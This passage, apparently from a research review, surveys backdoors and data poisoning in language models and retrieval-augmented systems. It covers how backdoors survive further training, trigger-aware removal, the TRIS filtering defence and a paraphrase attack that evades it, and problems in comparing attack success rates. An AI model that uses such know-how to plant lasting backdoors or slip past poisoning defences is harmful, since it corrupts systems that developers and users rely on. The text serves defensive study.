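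Other recent results differ on whether later training removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted during pre-training became visible only after fine-tuning had taught the model the chat format. In one model with 4 billion weights, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For a different trigger, the rates were only 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. All these rates use a generous measure that gives the model 32 attempts.

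How the attacker plants a backdoor also affects how well it survives further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that ordinary backdoors fade under repeated fine-tuning, while those designed to persist mostly survive. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, at least 1,700 further steps of clean pre-training slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. Every version had worked almost perfectly at first, but the rate of weakening depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training batches.

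Training aimed at the trigger is more reliable, as we would expect from the model with weights w and v. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trained backdoored models to state their own triggers, then used those triggers to remove the backdoors. The success rates of all five attacks tested fell to about 5% or less. When the triggers came from a standard search method instead, success rates were still between 36% and 100%.

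A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted several backdoors in each of six language models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others. Training on clean text alone had no effect, but this control lasted only 20 steps. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant backdoors and later remove them, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's.

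### Filtering a poisoned corpus

Deleting a false document repairs a retrieval corpus without any training, but a defender must first find it among possibly millions of others. Many defences therefore filter the documents the retriever selects and leave the corpus unchanged.

Bin Munir and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, TRIS, which has three filters. The first groups the retrieved documents using a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. The second removes documents that begin with nearly the same words as the question, as the poisoned documents in *PoisonedRAG* do. The third, which is optional, uses a language model to check whether each document contradicts the answer the model would give without any documents.

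| Question set | Attack success without the defence | With the first two filters | Correct answers under attack, without the defence | With the first two filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 13% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 32% | 76% |

These attackers did not know about the defence. Attackers who knew about it could paraphrase the question at the start of each document, which got past the second filter and hardly affected retrieval. The attack then succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions and 44% of HotpotQA. Adding the third filter reduced the success rate on Natural Questions to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

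Another weakness of such filters is that their designers often had one attack in mind, as Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShieldRAG*. False documents made by several methods have less in common, so grouping documents is less likely to separate them from genuine ones.

TRIS does not address poisoned training data. Its third filter relies on what a language model learned in training, so a model with corrupted weights could approve a false document or reject a true one.

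### Why success rates are hard to compare

Bin Munir and colleagues also compared TRIS with an earlier defence, RobustRAG. Under attack, RobustRAG answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly in the main test. In a smaller, 30-question test, the same setting gave 53.3%, and adjusting one threshold raised this to 66.7%. They could not explain the gap between 5% and 53.3%, and they do not claim that TRIS stops attacks better than a well-tuned RobustRAG.

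Attack success rates depend just as much on how researchers test the attacks. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, recreated the original tests of four attacks on image classifiers, then ran all four under the same conditions. Attackers could make only small changes to each image, and developers used standard training practices. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10.

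| Attack | Trigger? | Recreated original test | Common test, only the last layer trained | Common test, whole network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (the *Poison Frogs* method) | No | 92% | 22% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | No | 88% | 33% | 0.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Yes | 86% | 5% | 1.00% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Yes | 69% | 10% | 2.67% |

The middle column assumes that the attacker knows the part of the network that stays fixed. The common tests changed several conditions at once, but separate experiments showed that a single change could make an attack much less successful. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, a routine practice, reduced feature collision's success rate to 51% and convex polytope's to 19%. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for.

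Reporting what percentage of the training data was poisoned does not make the results of different attacks comparable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept that percentage at 1% and varied the size of the training set, attack success rates changed with no consistent pattern.

Even the ranking of two attacks can depend on the dataset. In networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, an attack called Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time and one called Bullseye Polytope succeeded 2.33% of the time. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes, Witches' Brew succeeded 32% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 44%. The TinyImageNet comparison used only 25 trials, too few to establish that Bullseye Polytope is better there, but Witches' Brew no longer had a large lead.

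Even attacks with the same goal, such as making a classifier mislabel an image, can be hard to compare. Comparisons between categories are harder still because the percentages measure different things. The success rate is a share of separate attempts in *Poison Frogs*, of triggered images in *BadNets* and of chosen questions in *PoisonedRAG*. Researchers measure indiscriminate poisoning by the loss of accuracy, so it has no comparable rate. A 97% success rate against a retrieval system and a 90% success rate against a road-sign detector therefore do not show which system is easier to attack.
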